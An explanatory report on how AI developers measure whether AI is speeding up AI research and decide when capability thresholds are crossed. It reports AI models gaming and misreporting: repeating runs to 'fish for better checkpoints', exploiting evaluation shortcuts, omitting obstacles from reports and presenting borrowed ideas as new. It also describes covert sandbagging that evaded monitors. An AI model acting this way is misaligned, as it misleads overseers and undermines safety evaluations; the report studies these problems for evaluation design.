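
### Why uplift is larger than acceleration

When AI makes researchers ten times more productive at one task, overall progress speeds up by much less than ten times, though people often treat the two as equal.

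AI does not help equally with all of a researcher's work, so the overall speedup is smaller than the speedup on the tasks it helps most. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. The work now takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the original time, so the researcher is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6, times as fast.

More of it disappears because research also needs computing power for experiments. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour and computing power matter equally, it is:

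research progress = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

With the same computing power, four times the labour produces twice the progress (4^0.5 = 2). The researchers who became 3.6 times as fast would therefore produce only 1.9 times the progress (3.6^0.5 ≈ 1.9).

Finally, this progress is only in algorithms, which are just one source of growth in effective compute. If algorithms and additional computing power each used to contribute half the growth, making algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast makes total growth (1 + 1.9) ÷ 2, or about 1.45, times as fast. A tenfold uplift on most of the work therefore makes total growth less than 1.5 times as fast.

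Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation in reverse. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for software alone to double overall progress, and widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result. Squaring these numbers gives a required labour uplift of between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep the same pace. Cotra therefore puts the uplift required today at around 10, with wide uncertainty.

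All of this assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power reasonably well. If it can't, acceleration is much harder to achieve. One standard way to represent poor substitution, with both inputs starting at 1, is:

research progress = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ labour + 1 ÷ computing power)

Four times the labour now gives 1.6 times the progress, and no amount of labour quite doubles it. In the example above, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, so AI labour alone could never reach the threshold, however good it became. In the extreme case, where every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and computing power, adding labour doesn't speed up progress unless computing power grows too.

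AI can loosen this limit by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper to run. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the pessimistic formula, but a bottleneck may not become visible until labour has grown much further.

### Asking the staff

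Surveys are the easiest way to estimate uplift. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected organisations in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI tools in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

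The staff may have estimated how long their AI-assisted work would have taken by hand, which can overstate how much AI sped them up. Someone who used AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour might truthfully say that it would have taken a day by hand, but without AI they might have drawn a rough one in ten minutes, or none at all. Counting lines of code can also overstate the speedup. Anthropic reported eight times as many lines of merged code, but the code could be wordier, or belong to programs that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

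METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Only 18 people answered one of Anthropic's questions about Mythos Preview, so one changed answer would move the result by more than five percentage points.

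By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly twelvefold uplift from internal models. With the Cobb-Douglas formula and an equal split between algorithms and computing power, this implies that overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast, close to what METR measured from benchmarks. The fourfold figure implies that it is 1.5 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging, but the formula's assumptions can be adjusted to reconcile many pairs of numbers.

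### Controlled trials with programmers

A controlled trial can measure how much AI speeds up work without relying on opinion. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), but the programmers thought afterwards that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

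The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers used much weaker tools on large projects where they were already experts. But it is still relevant that they overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk with better tools.

Newer trials by METR (2026) suggested that AI makes programmers faster, but the results were harder to interpret because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. If programmers withhold the tasks for which they depend on AI most, the trial leaves out the largest gains and underestimates the speedup. An AI developer could avoid this problem by assigning the tasks itself, though its staff may resent having to work without AI.

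Trials also cover only tasks that someone can finish and time, usually within hours. They don't measure the choice of which research direction to pursue, which may matter more than any of those tasks.

### Attribution

A faster trend and a large uplift can occur together without one causing the other. Google's threshold requires that AI caused the faster trend, while Anthropic's requires that it plausibly did.

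Extra computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for faster progress. If a developer's computing power starts growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, while its algorithms continue to improve threefold, effective compute grows 27-fold instead of ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is an acceleration of 1.5 without any help from AI. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic.

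A backlog of human ideas can have the same effect. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats this as the default explanation for OpenAI's loss record. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model around March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could quickly make several larger models with computing power it already had. The steep line after February reflects the company catching up, and it should flatten again once the backlog is gone. If it stays steep through 2027, gw's explanation will be much less convincing.

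The rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, with the first reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's change, because the assistants were not yet good enough. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, the same training method may explain both changes.

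A change of leader can also make a combined trend speed up even if no individual company has. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, but throughout that period OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose. An index of the best model from any developer can behave the same way.

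METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and progress without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. Actual progress is about 1.6 times that. Anthropic's threshold, however, compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Compared with the rate before October 2025, progress is around twice as fast, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

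Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

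Experiments can separate some causes of past AI progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training methods and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The two were mostly independent, so their effects could be estimated separately. The results may not hold for large models, which are probably less sensitive to data quality. Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only which changes helped, not whether a person or an AI system thought of them.

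Trend lines and surveys cannot measure the effect of AI on actual research. To do that, a developer would have to run an experiment on its own research. It could randomly assign some teams to work for a month with last year's models, then compare their results with those of the other teams. This would be expensive, ideas would spread between the groups, and a month is too short to reveal much about discoveries that take a year.

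### Records a developer would have to keep

Most of the disputes above arise because records are missing, and a developer can't reconstruct many of those records later. Testing each rival explanation requires different records.

| Rival explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| More computing power | Amounts used for each training run, for experiments and for running AI research agents |
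| More or better staff | Headcount and experience by team, with dates |
| A backlog of human ideas | A dated log of every change to the training process, its measured benefit, and who or what proposed, built and tested it |
| A training method adopted late | The date each method came into use, with scores for models trained with and without it |
| Easier or different tests | Scores of old models on the current tests, with the same tokenizer and the same limits on output |
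| Staff optimism | Answers to the same survey questions at fixed intervals, alongside randomised trials |

The log of changes has to include ideas that failed. If AI systems propose a hundred changes and people propose ten, and five from each group succeed, a log of only the successes makes the two groups look equally good. The log should also show how credit is divided when a person has the idea and AI does the rest, since this will often happen.

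Release dates are a poor basis for measuring whether AI is speeding up AI progress, because developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A developer should record when each model finished training and when researchers began using it. If AI is causing a speedup, progress should accelerate after researchers get a better model, most of all in the teams that use it heavily. An acceleration that began before the model was available needs a different explanation.

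Anthropic has begun to publish some of these figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. The first and third bear directly on how much progress to attribute to AI. However, AI's share of the work can overstate its contribution to the speedup, because the work left to people may limit the overall pace.

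The developer should also write down its method of analysis before it knows the result, including which models count, which years form the baseline, how it will distinguish a jump from a change in slope, and how much evidence it needs that AI was the cause. METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 came from different treatments of the same scores, so a company free to choose its method afterwards could report a figure above or below a doubling. The developer should also agree with its outside assessors on what they may publish. A breakdown of the acceleration by cause could consist entirely of ratios, which reveal much less to competitors than descriptions of training methods do.

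## Testing models on research work

A developer can detect acceleration only after its researchers have worked with a model for some time, but it can test the model's own research ability before anyone depends on the model. Such a test measures only how well the model does certain tasks under certain conditions, so the developer still has to judge how much of real research those tasks represent.

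### From task to result

One of OpenAI's tests is based on NanoGPT, a small language model. The model under test receives the training code and one H100, a data-centre chip, and has to change the code so that training reaches a set quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the formula for the grade:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

A score of 0 percent means no improvement, and 100 percent would mean training in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so it trains in 27.62 percent of the original time, or 3.6 times as fast. Doubling that speed would raise the score only to about 86 percent, so a few points near the top of the scale can represent a large improvement.

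The tasks have to match the developer's threshold. OpenAI's High level compares a model to a very good mid-career research engineer, so a test for it should contain the work such an engineer does. The developer also needs a human baseline, the result people achieve on the same tasks. The baseline depends on who the people are, how long they have and whether they can use AI. For example, the best human solution to the NanoGPT task is a much higher standard than a typical engineer's first attempt.

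Testers then need to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. The model needs suitable software, enough computing power and time, and ideally no safety training that makes it refuse the task. A model that fails a test could pass it later with better software. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. OpenAI treats its own scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

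Either a program or an expert can grade the work. A program costs little to run and grades consistently, but it can grade only tasks whose results can be scored as a number or as pass or fail. An expert can grade almost any task but may need days for each piece of work. The developer then compares the grade with a level it set in advance and uses the comparison as evidence for its formal ruling.

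### The developers' own tests

OpenAI has used the same five tests of self-improvement since it launched GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What the model has to do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
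| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small pretrained model in five hours | Progress towards the score of a finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to everyday work at OpenAI. Each bug took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The test also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs. This was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below OpenAI's indicative level for High.

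The test has only 41 bugs, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. If the bugs were a random sample of those that arise at OpenAI, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 63 and 88 percent. The human baseline is also uncertain. OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had fixed, so its staff as a group would score 100 percent, but a single mid-career engineer would probably score less. A model could therefore match that engineer while still failing many of the tasks.

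GPT-6 Astra also performed strongly on KernelGen 1P and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT. OpenAI cautions that success with such a small model does not demonstrate an ability to design and run pretraining at the frontier. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released outside the company at the High level for self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In its safety report on that model, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments". This distinction is useful if the developer makes it before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the developer could move a test with an inconvenient result to the second group.

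Anthropic has relied partly on outside testers. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT task, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's machine-learning research levels as not reached.

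### Training competitions

PostTrainBench Lite shows how a scoring rule can hide progress. The model under test receives a small pretrained model, one H100 and internet access, and has to choose the data and training methods that will improve it on a benchmark in areas such as mathematics or programming. The score measures how much of the gap it closes between the raw model and a reference version that has had further training:

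score = (submission − raw model) ÷ (reference version − raw model)

Suppose the raw model gets 20 percent on a mathematics test and the reference version gets 60. A submission that gets 50 earns a score of (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1, so any submission that gets 60 or more earns the same score. This hides the difference between a model that matches the reference and one that does much better, which could matter a great deal for a threshold.

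MLE-Bench Revised has a different weakness in that it doesn't compare models with people. OpenAI ranks each solution against a reference set that it generated by using extra computing power on the same problems. This ranking separates good models from very good ones, but it's hard to tell from a high rank whether a model is as useful as a research engineer.

High scores in such competitions seldom come from new ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI agents to AI research and development tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts at a task. Only three contained an approach that clearly went beyond established ones. Sixteen exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of these. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that agents on ten competition tasks tried unfamiliar approaches but couldn't turn them into better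 results.

Combining known techniques well is still valuable, and human engineers spend much of their time doing it. Exploiting shortcuts is a bigger problem for the test, because an automatic grader may score it as if it were research. OpenAI has another model check the PostTrainBench Lite attempts for cheating, such as training on the test's own answers, and any attempt found to have cheated gets a zero. A developer should also have people read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, since these are most likely to put a model over the threshold.

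### Reproducing a method and inventing one

Reproduction tests measure whether a model can carry out research when someone else has already had the idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists CORE-Bench as an example. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a published study and must reproduce the results. Epoch AI's InnovationEval first tested whether models could invent a method, which is harder, but later runs also tested reproduction.

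For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

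Under a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains outside the task, Sol's share dropped to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If random variation typically moves a result by one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups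 also presented borrowed ideas as new. A developer that graded these reports without checking the experiments would have overestimated both models.

By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These runs are little evidence of whether models can invent such a technique, since the models already knew it, but they show that implementing a known idea was still difficult.

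SDPO is a demanding standard because its inventors had already succeeded. Nobody knows how many skilled people would find something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions. InnovationEval also compared models against only one invention. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace inventive researchers, but weaker evidence about how they compare with average researchers. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

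### Open-ended research

Many research questions have no score to improve, so researchers have to decide what evidence would settle them and recognise when an approach has failed. One way to test whether a model can do this is to submit papers it has written to a conference, but conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that were accepted.

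Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agent's work. The papers' findings were not public, so the agent could not look them up. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is facing unfamiliar data.

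The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, additional computing credit, and web access. The reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

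The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. An AI reviewer they consulted rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

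Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw was probably not the main cause. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Even stronger evidence of poor research judgment wouldn't show how much that weakness slows a developer down. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on improving well-defined measures, a model with poor judgment could still speed up progress a great deal.

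The agents also worked alone. A researcher who checked in once a day might have sent them back to their better ideas, and developers are more likely to use models with this kind of supervision than without it. Which model people work with matters even in a tightly defined task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6 about 1.8 times as fast.

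### Work from a real organisation

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and its staff judge the output by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, the highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

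*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the two rounds are comparable, the Claude models gained 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's gained nothing. A developer that relied on the general index would have missed both the gap between the two models and the change between rounds.

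A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because the part it misses may be essential. For example, a report with good charts, clear prose and accurate sources is useless if it misses the main finding. Epoch AI observed this weakness in models doing research tasks, and also found that they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the conclusion here also depends on which humans the models are compared with.

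The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' two papers, but both were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Developers should therefore be cautious about using AI to grade research that only experts can judge, even though doing so would be much cheaper.

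### Task length

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, lets the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

On this curve, a model with a time horizon of 12 hours succeeds at 50 percent of 12-hour tasks, 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. METR also fits the steepness of the curve, so the actual percentages vary. Whatever the steepness, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work reliably for 12 hours.

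Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the time horizons of leading models as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. But METR noted in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model's horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and a handful of long tasks.

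The human times are uncertain as well. METR's original analysis averaged the times of people who completed a task and left out those who failed. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failures, which lengthened the estimated task times and raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled people, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore more reliable for measuring a trend than for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed limit.

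New tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist time, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Another LessWrong post proposed a two-month limit. Testing for it with tasks of about 330 working hours would take 33,000 hours and, at the same rate, cost more than ten million dollars. Large developers can afford this, but the work would take months, while the models kept improving.

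*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with those of Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI, though each group used different tasks and graders.

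### Replacing a test that has stopped working

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI stopped relying on Monorepo-Bench, a test of changes to its own code, because it was becoming saturated. It also dropped OPQA, a set of research questions, after a review found that some were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. Impossible problems are especially misleading in a threshold test. If a tenth of the problems have no solution, a model that solves all the others scores 90 percent and may appear to fall just short of the threshold.

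Replacing a saturated test is reasonable, but it can also delay when a developer has to act. If the developer introduces a harder test each time its models pass the old one, the latest score may never reach the required level. To avoid this, the developer should state what the old result implied about the threshold before retiring the test. It should also run several older models on the new test so that readers can see whether the required level has risen.

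Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, and OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance.

A developer can check a low score by giving a second team the same model, more computing power and a few weeks to raise the score. If the team succeeds easily, the first score underestimated what the model can do. If the team fails, the developer has better grounds to conclude that the model is below the threshold, at least until someone finds a better way to use the model.

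## Declaring the threshold reached

A framework's consequences take effect only after someone at the company weighs the evidence, such as a high test score or a faster rate of progress, and decides that the threshold has been reached. The evidence often conflicts, and the people judging it work for a company that may lose time and money if they decide it has been.

### From an alert to a published ruling

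The decision that a model has reached a threshold usually begins with an alert. Google can base its alert thresholds on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. In principle, a research team that noticed a new model doing most of the team's work could set off an alert before any benchmark did. Outside experts may help with the closer assessment that follows.

Google also carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. A later version needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. To decide whether one is needed, Google examines saved versions of the model after further training. It considers their size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may run a lighter set of its early-warning tests.

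This timing suits a weapons threshold better than a research one, because a model can speed up Google's research as soon as its researchers start using it, which may be months before release. Google's review of high-risk internal uses applies to models that have already reached one of its levels, so a late ruling would delay that review too. A developer could avoid the problem by requiring a full assessment before a model's first use in research. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, but those tests covered the model's behaviour rather than its research ability.

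After the assessment, the company compares the test results with its own experience of using the model. Someone then recommends whether to declare the threshold reached, someone more senior approves the decision, and the company publishes it, usually in the model's system card.

Evidence can change after it is published. OpenAI amended GPT-6 Astra's system card on three days in the month the model launched, and one amendment corrected scores from a misconfigured health test. If a similar mistake affected a test of self-improvement, the company would need to explain whether its ruling on the threshold still stood.

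Governments may learn more than the public does. If a Google model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to give the appropriate authorities relevant information, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. Because this applies only to unmitigated risks, Google could decide that its safeguards were good enough and that it had nothing to report.

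### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Under the company's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. For GPT-6 Astra, both the committee and the company's leadership relied on an internal report about safeguards that included details too sensitive to publish.

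Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the framework, made the final ruling together under the version in force until February 2026. Version 3.0 kept the officer and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain its overall risk assessment and its decisions to proceed. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what competitors already create. A ruling that a model is below the threshold does not need their approval. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board to sign off on every model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden.

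Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but its framework does not name the committee or person who decides, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

Having one group recommend and another decide is useful only if there is a record of when they disagree. A developer could publish whether its leadership followed the recommendation without revealing anything about its models.

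A company's willingness to declare a threshold reached also depends on what the declaration would require. Anthropic admitted that its old framework had given it a reason not to declare thresholds reached, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. It dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026 and told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI research. That sequence fits the company's argument, but one case can't establish that the change made Anthropic more candid. The obvious drawback is that a declaration becomes easier to make because it has fewer consequences.

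### Weighing tests against the company's own record

Google counts its own progress as evidence that a research threshold has been reached, but not a weapons threshold, because it doubts that outsiders will put more effort into machine-learning research than it does. A simpler reason is that Google runs a large AI research programme and no weapons programme, so it has a record of work before and after a model arrived only in AI research.

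The argument is good but has limits. A company can try hard to use a model without using it well, and a rival with better software or more adaptable teams might get more from it. A company that is slow to adopt its own tools would find little acceleration and conclude that the tools were weak. The record also covers only models that researchers have already used, so it can't replace tests of a new one.

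When the tests and the record disagree, the direction of the disagreement suggests where to look. If a model does well on tests but research hasn't sped up, researchers may not have learned to use it yet or may be waiting for computing power. If a model does badly on tests but research has sped up, the tests may have missed something, or something else may have caused the speedup. It would be unwise to rely on the tests in the second case, because they are only meant to predict what happens in actual research.

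OpenAI had to weigh evidence of both kinds in September 2026. On 3 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored below its indicative level for High on the test of debugging research experiments. OpenAI considers this test a possible early sign of research ability because many of its tasks require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. Four days later, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI had reached a milestone in research automation, with agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across its research teams.

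Both reports can be right, since agents could speed up many experiments and still have less impact than High requires. But the milestone is the kind of internal evidence Google favours, and a ruling is more convincing if the company explains how much weight it gave each kind of evidence.

The model itself can also distort internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Researchers who judge an agent mainly by its reports may therefore think it achieved more than it did. The company can check a sample of the work behind the reports before counting them as evidence.

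### Three standards of proof

A developer has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. It can wait until it has shown that the model reached the threshold, act as soon as it cannot rule this out, or treat every new model as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

GPT-6 Astra's debugging score, for example, has a plausible range of 63 to 88 percent because the test included few bugs. If the threshold were 80 percent, a developer that required proof that the model had reached it would not act, because most of that range is below 80. A developer that acted whenever it could not rule this out would have to act, because part of the range is above 80. A developer that required proof that the model was below the threshold would also have to act. These last two rules differ for a model that nobody has tested. Requiring proof that a model is below the threshold means treating an untested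 model as over it by default, whereas "cannot rule out" usually means that some test or expert has given a reason for doubt.

The best choice depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F from false alarms, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M from misses. The developer should therefore act when:

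p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the threshold has been reached is above 10 percent. Waiting until it is 90 percent sure makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, which would be an odd assumption for a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes.

False alarms harm a company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. A company that halted training by mistake would lose far more, and after several false alarms its staff might stop taking the threshold seriously. The harm from a missed threshold is harder to estimate, because a model capable of AI research would be working without the safeguards intended for it and may help build its successor before the company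 rules again.

A developer can reasonably require more or less evidence depending on what a ruling triggers. If the ruling only adds monitoring, a false alarm does fairly little harm, and "cannot rule out" is an easy standard to justify. If the ruling halts all development, the company will want stronger evidence, although missing a model that dangerous would also be worse. The company can start preparing on weak evidence and keep the higher standard for the halt itself.

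OpenAI used two standards when it assessed Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model had. By announcing its doubts first, OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards while it was still collecting evidence.

OpenAI's rulings on self-improvement have been more definite. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in the family as High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risk, which it could do without proof that they had reached that level. For self-improvement, the card reports a finding that none of the models reached High, though that finding does not show how close the decision was.

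It is becoming harder to show that a model is below a threshold. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A low score from such a model is weak evidence by itself. A developer that demanded proof would therefore also need evidence from actual use, or from a team that had tried hard to raise the score and failed.

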